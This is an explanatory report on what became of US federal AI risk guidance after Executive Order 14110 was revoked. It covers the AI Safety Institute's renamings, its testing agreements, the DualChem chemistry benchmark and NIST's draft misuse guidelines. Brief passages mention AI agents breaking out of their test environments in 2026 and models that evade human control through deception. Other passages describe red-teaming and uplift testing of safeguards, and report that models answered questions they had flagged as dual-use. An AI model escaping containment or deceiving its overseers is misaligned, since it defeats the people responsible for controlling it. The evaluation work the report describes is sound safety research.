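# What happened to US federal AI risk guidance after Executive Order 14110 was revoked

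## What Executive Order 14110 required and how it was revoked

Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was the centrepiece of President Joe Biden's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Signed on 30 October 2023, it required US federal departments to write risk assessments, technical guidelines, reports and draft regulations, with most of the safety work due within nine months. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, after agencies had finished most of the writing.

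In a Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) article published two days after the revocation, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, said the agencies' reports were helping to inform companies, other federal agencies and state governments. A company that builds AI models may use a federal guideline as its baseline, the shared reference against which it measures its own testing, and an auditor or regulator may do the same. Whether the guideline still counts after the order behind it is revoked depends largely on what kind of document it is.

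### What a president can do by executive order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal officials. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service paper, that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated to him.

Most of EO 14110 directed federal officials, which is what executive orders ordinarily do. To require anything of companies, Biden had to rely on powers granted by Congress. He cited the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for planned rules on cloud-computing providers with foreign customers. The order's definition of "agency" excluded the independent regulatory agencies, which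 have traditionally had some independence from the White House, and Biden could only encourage them to join the work on critical infrastructure.

Executive orders do not expire when a president leaves office. Richards explains that a sitting president can revoke a predecessor's order immediately, for any reason and without consulting the other branches, unless Congress has written the order into statute. Congress had not done so with EO 14110. Richards gives the example of a notice about union membership that federal contractors had to post. George H. W. Bush required it in 1992, Bill Clinton dropped the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001 and Barack Obama dropped it again in 2009.

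### What Biden wanted from the agencies

Biden presented risk management as the way to get the benefits of AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with AI's "promise and peril" and lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security among the harms of irresponsible use. Its eight principles cover safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

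The security provisions depended on a new category, the "dual-use foundation model". Biden defined it as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and uses across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. His examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if it had safeguards.

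The documents that agencies wrote in response to the order differed greatly in legal force. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance, had 270 days to produce guidelines for developers, including guidelines on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Such guidance is voluntary until a law, contract or policy adopts it. Reports have even less force because they inform the president or the public and contain no requirements to comply with.

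Memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) bind federal agencies. They affect companies indirectly, when an agency writes the terms into a contract. Regulations can bind companies directly, but only once an agency has made them final. A new administration can easily drop a proposed regulation.

Biden had also planned to make some voluntary guidance mandatory. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was to incorporate NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, White House officials were to coordinate steps to make all or part of them mandatory. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed a federal screening framework. Developers and laboratories therefore had reason in 2024 to expect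 that parts of the voluntary guidance might become mandatory. Revoking the order removed the instruction to make that change.

According to Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from a Washington law firm, the Biden administration reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met their goals under the order, except for a few with deadlines in 2025. The administration was assessing its own work, and meeting a deadline did not always mean finishing a document. NIST's guidelines on the misuse of AI models, for example, were still a draft. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the rulemaking and the reporting by companies both halted on 20 January 2025.

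The deadlines below are counted from the date of the order, and "reported finished" is based on the Biden administration's account. The law firm Wiley dates the second OMB memorandum to October 2024, but Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) dates it to September.

| Product | Author | Date | Legal type | State on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
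| Assessments of AI risk in critical-infrastructure sectors | Agencies responsible for each sector, reporting to DHS | Due 28 January 2024, then yearly | Reports to the Homeland Security secretary | First round reported finished |
| Report on AI-specific cybersecurity risks for financial institutions | Treasury Department | Due 28 March 2024 | Public report on best practices | Reported finished |
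| Report on AI and CBRN threats | DHS | Due 27 April 2024 | Report to the president | Reported finished |
| Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Due 27 April 2024 | Guidance for suppliers, with a planned condition on research grants | Reported finished |
| Generative AI profile of the AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | July 2024 | Voluntary guidance | Published |
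| Guidelines on managing the misuse of AI models (AI 800-1) | NIST | Due 26 July 2024 | Voluntary guidance | Public draft |
| Report on models whose weights are widely available | National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), Commerce Department | Due 26 July 2024 | Report to the president | Reported finished |
| Memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 on agencies' use and purchase of AI | OMB | March 2024; September or October 2024 | Binding on federal agencies | In force |
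| National security memorandum on AI | President, on a White House draft | 2024 | Directive to national security agencies | In force |
| Reporting by AI developers and by cloud providers | Commerce Department | First steps due 28 January 2024 | Compulsory demand and proposed regulations | Halted |

Some of the work the order required was not yet due when it was revoked. A council of federal data officers had until 26 July 2024 to write guidelines for checking whether government datasets could help someone build CBRN weapons, and agencies then had 180 days to check their own data. If the council used all its time, the checks were due on 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation. Counting the same way, OMB had until June 2025 to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their official digital content.

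### The case for ending it

Trump's revoking order, EO 14148, published in the Federal Register as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), gives no reason that concerns AI. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism". The White House gave its reasons for dropping the AI order three days later in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). The fact sheet calls Biden's order "dangerous" and objects to "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI", arguing that burdensome requirements would stifle private innovation and put American technological leadership at risk. It also argues that AI systems should be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

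The White House's criticism of EO 14110 as burdensome fits some parts of the order much better than others. Developers had to meet reporting requirements, and further mandates were under consideration. But Biden addressed most of his instructions to federal agencies, and NIST guidelines that companies may ignore are hard to describe as government control. By the White House's reasoning, the obvious target was the reporting rules, not the guidance.

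Critics of the repeal mostly objected that nothing took the order's place. Alondra Nelson, who helped write the order, told Axios (2025) that a repeal "with no thoughtful replacement" was self-defeating and dangerous. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, by contrast, told the IAPP that Biden's order broadly resembled the AI orders of Trump's first term, which had also asked agencies for trustworthy AI that protected privacy and individual rights. In its fact sheet, the White House takes credit for those earlier orders, including the first federal guidance on how agencies should adopt AI.

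### The revocation, step by step

Trump revoked EO 14110 through EO 14148, which lists it as item (ggg) among the 78 orders and memoranda revoked in Section 2. Section 3(b) directs the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review what agencies had done under all 78 and to "rescind, replace, or amend" those actions as appropriate. Section 3(c) requires a separate review of all national security memoranda issued under Biden, with recommendations due within 45 days.

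The same day, Trump froze new regulation. According to Covington's *President Trump’s Executive Orders and Memoranda* (2025), the freeze required agencies to withdraw rules sent to the Federal Register but not yet published, and asked them to consider delaying recently issued rules by 60 days. It also covered guidance documents. The freeze had little effect on reports and guidelines that agencies had issued months earlier, but it could affect unpublished or very recent ones.

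EO 14179 followed on 23 January. Its text, in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets a new policy in section 2: to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Section 5 then applies that policy to the leftovers of EO 14110:

1. Three White House officials (the science and technology assistant, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security advisor) review every policy, directive, regulation, order or other action that agencies took under EO 14110.
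2. With the agency heads, they identify any action that is or may be inconsistent with the new policy, or an obstacle to it.
3. The agency heads suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".
4. Where that takes time, they grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allow until the change is final.

The test in the second step is very loose and leaves the judgment to the reviewers. A reviewer who thinks caution slows companies down could find that almost any document about AI risk "may be" inconsistent with dominance, while one who thinks buyers prefer systems they can trust could find almost none that are. Newsday pointed out that the order does not name the policies that were supposedly holding AI back. It singles out only the two OMB memoranda, which OMB had to revise as necessary within 60 days.

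EO 14148 had already revoked EO 14110 when Trump signed EO 14179 on 23 January, but there has been some confusion about the sequence, partly because of the White House's own account. Its fact sheet of 23 January credits EO 14179 with the revocation, and section 1 of that order also describes it as revoking existing AI policies. Section 5, however, refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Trump's letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), attributes the revocation to EO 14148.

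### Why the published documents stayed in place

Revoking an order like EO 14110, which instructs agencies to produce something, releases them from any work they have not done. But a guideline that NIST has already published is NIST's own act, and withdrawing it takes a further step. Presidents have drafted revocations with this in mind. When Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, Richards notes, he separately instructed OMB and the agencies to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that implemented them. That instruction would have been unnecessary if the revocation had rescinded them automatically. Trump gave a similar instruction in Section 5 of EO 14179, but he ordered a review first rather than a general rescission.

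Some federal AI activity also had a basis other than EO 14110. Both of Trump's orders state that they do not impair agencies' legal authority. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, noted that the government had set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST separately from the order and on its own legal footing, but it could not tell whether the institute would continue. It also judged that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was probably "no longer operative". It is doubtful that the revocation had this legal effect, because the Blueprint came before EO 14110, in which Biden cites it as a step already taken. The judgment is more plausible as a guess about how much attention the new officials would pay to the Blueprint.

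Lawyers and trade bodies expected finished documents to survive and unfinished work to suffer. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, told the IAPP that the completed recommendations and reports would likely stay in place unless agencies tried to replace them. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted the same for standalone products such as NIST's generative AI profile, "barring specific objections from the new administration", but described the order's other kinds of work as more vulnerable. Givens went furthest and considered the order's work complete whether or not Trump rescinded it.

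The law firms were more cautious. Wiley called the fate of many efforts uncertain and expected the new administration to revisit at least some of OMB's guidance. It also noted that two AI-related orders from Biden's last weeks, on data centres and cybersecurity, remained intact. *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth in The National Law Review, said it was unclear which activities should stop and whether the revocation affected final rules that drew partly on EO 14110. It cited the Commerce Department's framework on AI diffusion and a health department rule on the transparency of algorithms.

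Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was less worried about the documents themselves than about how companies would respond. He expected the reversal to embolden them to pause their adoption of safety measures. He told the IAPP that the result was a "live experiment" in whether the industry would voluntarily keep up what it had asked the government not to require.

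The White House does not appear to have published the results of the review that EO 14179 ordered, and the order does not require it to. No official list of the actions that the reviewers identified seems to be public. The AI Action Plan, which the same order commissioned and the White House released in July 2025, does not provide one either. *Trump’s Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the plan's deregulatory section as directing OMB to lead a government-wide effort to "identify, revise, or repeal regulations". That is a new instruction to look for obstacles, six months after the first. Working out what the review changed therefore means looking at what each agency did with its own documents.

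## The AI Safety Institute and its two changes of name

Several of the documents came from a small body inside NIST. The Commerce Department founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its guidance is voluntary, so its influence on developers depends on the body's expertise and its access to their models. A company that adopted an AISI document in 2024 would want to know whether the people now responsible for it still have the same mandate.

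### What Biden's officials set up

The Commerce Department announced the institute the week Biden signed EO 14110, while its secretary, Gina Raimondo, was at an AI Safety Summit in the UK. According to the department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, especially the evaluation of the most advanced models, and would support the department's duties under the order. It would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide testing environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks and "address known impacts". The department also promised to work with academia, industry, civil society and similar institutes in allied countries.

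Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped shape Biden's order, as the first director. Elham Tabassi, who had led the writing of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer. In the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly said that the institute's first priority was to carry out the tasks in the order, and that she also hoped to build "a long-term asset for the country and the world". The revocation removed the first aim and left the second in doubt. The department had explained the institute's purpose largely in terms of the order, although the Conference Board was probably right that the institute had its own legal basis.

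The institute's strategic vision of May 2024 was based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The Commerce Department's accompanying release included the argument that "safety fosters innovation". Biden's officials were therefore defending safety work as good for industry a year before Trump's officials added "innovation" to the institute's name.

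### Lutnick's task list of June 2025

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the first name change on 3 June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI six tasks, which correspond to the founding announcement as follows.

| Subject | AISI, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Guidelines and best practices on security; help for industry in developing voluntary standards | Kept, without "safety" |
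| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No task | Dropped |
| Testing environments | For researchers studying emerging risks and known impacts | No task | Dropped |
| Evaluating advanced models | A central purpose, with no limit by type of risk | Unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, under voluntary agreements | Kept and narrowed |
| Foreign systems | No task | Assess adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign systems, hidden backdoors, malign influence and the state of competition | Added |
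| Partners at home | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Industry's "primary point of contact"; coordination with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Civil society and academia not mentioned |
| Other countries | Align work with allied institutes | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation; ensure US dominance of standards | Replaced |

The comparison is limited because the department wrote the 2023 list for a body that did not yet exist, and a task missing from a press statement may continue anyway. International work is the clearest example. Lutnick's list does not mention allied institutes, yet NIST's 2026 news items include joint work by CAISI and its British counterpart, as well as a set of practices from an international network on AI measurement and evaluation. By then, Britain had also changed its institute's name from the AI Safety Institute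 to the AI Security Institute.

Lutnick's list also confines evaluations to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". EO 14110 had also covered models that evade human control through deception. A sceptical official could have used "demonstrable" to exclude that risk as speculative, but the body took it up after AI agents began to break out of their test environments. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes guidance that CAISSI and two security agencies published on 16 October 2026 about agents that take significant actions without being instructed to.

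Lutnick's reasons are harder to match to the record. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. But AISI had no power to regulate, and Lutnick gave no example of censorship. Perhaps he was thinking of the reporting rules, or of Biden's plans to make some guidance mandatory. In the rest of the statement, which is less combative, he justifies the change as a way to use the department's expertise to understand AI capabilities and find vulnerabilities in American and foreign systems. AISI could have described its own work the same way.

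### "Super intelligence" and the third name

The second change of name followed from EO 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The Hindustan Times printed its full text. Section 1 gives the reason for the order, which is that current systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they coined the term "artificial intelligence". Section 2(a) directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits.

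Two provisions limit the effect on existing guidance:

- Section 2(b) does not require agencies to alter earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants "or other historical documents". They may still choose to do so.
- Section 3(a) defines super intelligence as whatever the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence covers, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code.

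For now, a federal document about "SI" covers the same systems as an older one about "AI". The new guidance is not limited to systems more intelligent than people, which is what AI researchers usually mean by "superintelligence".

The definition may change. Section 3(b) gave the president's science and technology assistant, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and any changes to existing laws it would require. Counting from the date of the order, his proposal was due on 28 November 2026. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the change of words should be mostly administrative in the near term, but contracts, grant programmes, reporting obligations and agency guidance all use the statutory definition. If Congress changed it, their scope could change without anyone editing them. State laws and industry standards would still refer to AI, so companies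 might have to work with two sets of definitions.

By the following day, NIST had retitled its main AI topic page. The menu of the page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under that heading. The centre's own page also mixes old and new names, with a "CAISI Assessment" from the summer still listed below the new name. In renaming the centre, the department rearranged the words and added "Advancing", which keeps the initials close to the old ones. A plain substitution would have produced something like "Center for Super Intelligence Standards and Innovation".

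The second renaming barely changed the centre's tasks. The late November 2026 version of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats all six items from Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that "NIST staff" replaces two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the division that hosts the AI Risk Management Framework. This may be only an editorial change.

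### The testing agreements

The centre gets access to unreleased models mainly through its agreements with developers. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Biden-era institute signed them, and they remained in place after EO 14110 was revoked and the AISI name was dropped.

CAISI later renegotiated them, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the renegotiation as a way to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. It does not specify which terms changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies gave up more or less than before.

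It gives more detail on how the testing works. Government evaluators can examine a model before its public release and again afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets evaluators measure what a model can do rather than how reliably it refuses. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that the centre convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which goes somewhat beyond the "unclassified evaluations" in Lutnick's list. NIST reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

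The arrangement depends on the companies' consent. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if officials also encourage the largest companies to evaluate themselves or hire outside evaluators. One answer is that the government has advantages most hired firms lack, such as classified knowledge of weapons and independence from the developer's fees. These advantages only matter while the centre has the staff to use its access and the freedom to report what it finds.

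### Evaluations the public has heard about

Few of the 40 or more evaluations are public. NIST lists two from 2026 under a model's name, and both are of Chinese models. One is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April, and the other is GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI could test them without asking the developers and had no confidential agreements with them to limit what it published. Lutnick's new instruction to assess adversaries' systems gave it another reason to publish. As a result, the public record contains more about the models that American officials worry about as competitors than about the American models that most American companies use.

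A benchmark from October 2026 shows in more detail what the centre's methods involve. DualChem is the first to come out of a partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. The partners announced the arrangement in February 2025, when the body was still called AISI, so the project has lasted through all three names. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the design:

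1. Experts assembled 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.
2. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, not openly harmful. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of how to synthesise a protein, a process that could serve good or bad ends.
3. Scale put the questions to roughly 30 frontier models. It looked at whether the answers were accurate, how the models' ratings of a question's danger compared with those of experts, and whether the models answered questions that they had themselves recognised as dual-use.
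4. Scale held the questions back from publication, so that developers could not train on them.

Models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Their severity ratings differed significantly from the experts'. They also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use. Sehwag had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more freely in the opposite case, but she found no such pattern.

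Scale built and ran the test that produced these figures, and the secrecy that protects the questions also makes the results difficult for others to check. Accuracy on chemistry questions also does not establish uplift, the measured gain in a person's performance from using a model, because a novice with a correct answer may still be unable to use it in a laboratory. The centre addressed that problem separately in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft it issued for public comment on 24 November. The finding about refusals is probably more useful to developers, because it points to a flaw in the safeguards that they can test for themselves.

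### The consortium

NIST also kept the consortium it had launched around the institute in February 2024, but changed its emphasis. At the launch, Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, spoke of bringing together industry, academia, civil society and government to measure AI's capabilities, limitations and impacts (NIST, 2024). By 2026 NIST was saying that the consortium would "focus on AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measurement science and evaluation. By October it had become the NIST SI Consortium, and its Task Group 8 commented on the guidance about uncontrolled agents.

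The six groups' technical work on how to measure and evaluate AI would have fitted the original consortium well enough, but the stated reason for doing it had changed.

### Directors, money and the White House

The centre's leadership has been much less stable than its agreements. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and replaced him within days. Accounts of the reason differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a department official's statement that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and cites sources who said the decision came during Burns's onboarding. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal battle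 with the company at the time. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

The two accounts are compatible, since "a different direction" could describe almost any motive. Burns's last job would have raised a conflict-of-interest question under any president, because the centre tests Anthropic's models. But if the Post is right about the White House's role, political considerations affected who held a technical position.

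Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, served for three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as the centre's acting director. He was still doing both jobs in early November, when the Associated Press looked into the centre.

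The Associated Press (AP) put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It called the centre "tiny" and mentioned departures, but gave no headcount. OpenAI had already asked policymakers for more money and support for the centre. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had recently become more involved and that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre prominence and funds. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre, so the claim rests on the two former officials.

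The agency's further claim, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", is too broad. The guidance on uncontrolled agents had appeared three weeks earlier, and the draft on uplift followed two weeks later. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the centre seems to have kept publishing guidelines but largely stopped publishing results on particular models. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in late November the only assessment of a named model on its page was the one of GLM-5.2. The loss of these results matters a good deal to anyone who wants to use the centre as a reference, because an outside expert can judge a guideline by reading it but cannot check an unpublished evaluation.

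### A new label or a new purpose?

Observers disagreed about the June 2025 renaming from the start. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the new centre's focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation as a sign that the administration understood innovation and security to "go hand in hand". His organisation also traced NIST's work on frontier AI to Trump's first term, which made the change look like a continuation. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a pivot from a vision of AI governance that stressed long-term risk and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

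Carson's reading fits the testing work best. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued and three more companies joined, and the Scale partnership produced its first result. Carvao's fits the way in which the centre has described its priorities. At a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

- spreading AI through the US economy
- shaping the international environment to favour the adoption of American AI
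- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

None of the five mentions harm to the public, and an evaluation of whether a model helps people make weapons would have to fall under "secure deployment".

On balance, the first renaming did change the centre's purpose, though less than Lutnick's rhetoric or Carvao's contrast suggests. The centre still studies catastrophic misuse, because that is also a security problem. Its mission no longer includes work on harms that do not threaten national security, and it has no evident reason to maintain guidance on them. The second renaming seems to have changed only the name. The centre's troubles in the autumn of 2026 had more to do with its leadership and its relations with the White House than with the words "super intelligence".

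### The missing statute

The Commerce Department created AISI by announcement and gave it a new mission by press statement nineteen months later, without needing a vote in Congress for either step. Some members want to settle the centre's status in law, and Carson said in 2025 that lawmakers needed to give it enough resources and authority. The most prominent advocate, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for Congress to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST by statute. MeriTalk reported his position in April 2026 without naming a bill, which suggests interest in the House but not that legislation is close to passing. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would protect the content of the centre's work only if Congress also wrote its tasks into the law, including any duty to publish evaluations.

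## NIST's unfinished guidelines on the misuse of AI models

AI 800-1 is NIST's advice to developers on how to stop people from using powerful AI models to cause serious harm. Biden ordered the guidance in EO 14110, and the AI Safety Institute published two drafts for comment, both titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The first (NIST, 2024) came out on the deadline, 26 July 2024, in a batch of NIST releases that Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, called a "down-to-the-wire rollout". The second (NIST, 2025) followed on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

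The guidelines cover deliberate misuse. NIST's examples include making weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and generating sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented. The guidelines don't cover accidents or harms from small specialised models. Most of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments would also be excluded, because nobody was deliberately misusing the agents.

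The second draft lists 20 practices under seven objectives. Each practice has recommendations and a list of records that would show whether a developer had followed it. A developer may replace any practice with another, but NIST then suggests keeping similar records and writing down why the alternative works at least as well. These records matter to anyone who wants to use the guidelines as a baseline, because an auditor can ask to see them.

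### Predicting and planning before training

The first objective is to identify the risk, starting before the model exists. The developer forecasts the model's capabilities from "proxy models", which are similar models already in use. If a weaker model already poses a misuse risk in some area, the developer should prioritize measuring the new model in that area. Where the forecast is uncertain, NIST advises measuring more often during training and preparing stronger safeguards.

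The developer then writes a set of threat profiles. Each describes a type of attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, the tasks where the model would help, and the harm at the end of the chain. The chain matters because serious harm often depends on things a model cannot supply, such as equipment or a means of distribution. NIST accepts that existing controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more than the model does. For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, taking into account the tools attackers already have.

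Under the second objective, the developer plans safeguards for each worrying capability, writes down why they should be enough, and sets aside the staff and time to build them. The plan should also include concrete steps to take if later tests show the safeguards fall short.

The third objective is to protect the model from unauthorised access "if necessary". The main concern is that outsiders or staff could steal the weights (the model's parameters). Some models depend on secrecy to keep misuse risk down. In one of the firmest recommendations in either draft, NIST advises developers to build such a model only once they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and to adjust or halt development if that risk rises.

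### Testing the model and its safeguards

The fourth objective covers two kinds of test. One kind, capability tests, measures what the model can do when someone tries hard to improve its performance. Evaluators should refine the prompts, give the model software tools and fine-tune it (train it further on selected data). NIST asks developers to consider, when they interpret the results, that attackers may have more time or money than the evaluators. It also suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving on to expensive ones only if the cheap ones are inconclusive or point to a risk.

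An appendix on measurement explains what different tests can prove. Tests range from tasks very close to the real misuse, or safe substitutes that need the same skills, to tasks much easier than the real one. A model that fails an easy test will presumably fail at the real task too, so an easy test can rule out a risk, but passing it proves very little about whether the model could carry out the misuse.

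That logic was already doubtful when NIST published it. In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST concedes that tests simpler than the real task are often of limited use, because the best models often match human experts on them. The models it cites as evidence include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both from 2024. A developer testing a 2026 model would probably have to skip the simplest tests in this field and start with harder ones.

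The other kind of test is red-teaming the safeguards. NIST wants the red team to have a specific goal, relevant expertise, an incentive to succeed and at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If the team works on a substitute task, it should be no harder than the real one, so that failing it suggests the team would fail the real task too. The developer should also find out how much access the team needs to succeed, from ordinary use of a hosted service to having the model's weights.

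### Deciding on release and watching what follows

The fifth objective is to mitigate the risk before release. NIST wants evidence that safeguards work before a developer relies on them, because they are often brittle. A model that refuses a harmful request will often comply if someone rewords it. The developer estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and if it cannot manage that risk adequately, it should consider changing or delaying the release. For example, it might offer the model to a small group first, or run it as a hosted service before publishing the weights.

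The sixth objective is to monitor for misuse after release and respond to it. Automated systems can scan for suspicious use and pass cases to people, which saves money and protects the privacy of most users. Developers should also protect and reward people who report problems, pay bounties for flaws, and promise not to sue outside researchers acting in good faith or to restrict their accounts.

The seventh objective is disclosure. Developers should publish regular reports on their test methods and results, their safeguards and how they decide on releases, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They should also share verified reports of misuse with incident databases and other developers.

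| Objective | Main records |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify | Proxy models and expected differences from them; threat profiles; a risk assessment for each profile; past predictions compared with what happened |
| 2. Plan | Criteria for matching safeguards to capabilities; the case that the safeguards are adequate; steps to take if they are not |
| 3. Protect | Evidence about the risk of unauthorised access; a summary of security measures |
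| 4. Measure | Test tasks, results and methods in reproducible detail; each red team's goal, expertise, resources, access and success |
| 5. Mitigate | Safeguards and evidence that they work; the access and assessed risk for each release; the basis for the decision |
| 6. Monitor | Monitoring methods; the incident process; policies on reporting, disclosure, safe harbour and bounties |
| 7. Disclose | A public report; a list of who else receives information and of what kind; the process for reporting incidents |

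NIST allows developers to withhold sensitive records in the table or share them only with national security officials. The most useful record may be the comparison of past predictions with what happened, which NIST added in the second draft. It can show that a developer's forecasts were wrong, while most of the other records show that the developer followed a process.

### Marginal risk, with invented numbers

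NIST asks developers to manage marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. The most direct way to measure it is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not.

Suppose a developer recruits 200 people without specialist training and sets them a harmless laboratory task that needs skills similar to those for a dangerous one. Half have ordinary internet access, and the other half also have the new model with its safeguards switched off. The numbers are invented, and NIST sets no threshold at which a developer should hold a model back.

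| Invented result | Success with internet only | Success with internet and model | Gain | Meaning for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model barely helps | 10% | 12% | 2 points | No clear reason to hold the model back, but the study may be too small |
| The model helps a lot | 10% | 40% | 30 points | Release only with safeguards that survive red-teaming, or delay |
| The task is already easy | 60% | 62% | 2 points | Withholding the model would prevent little |

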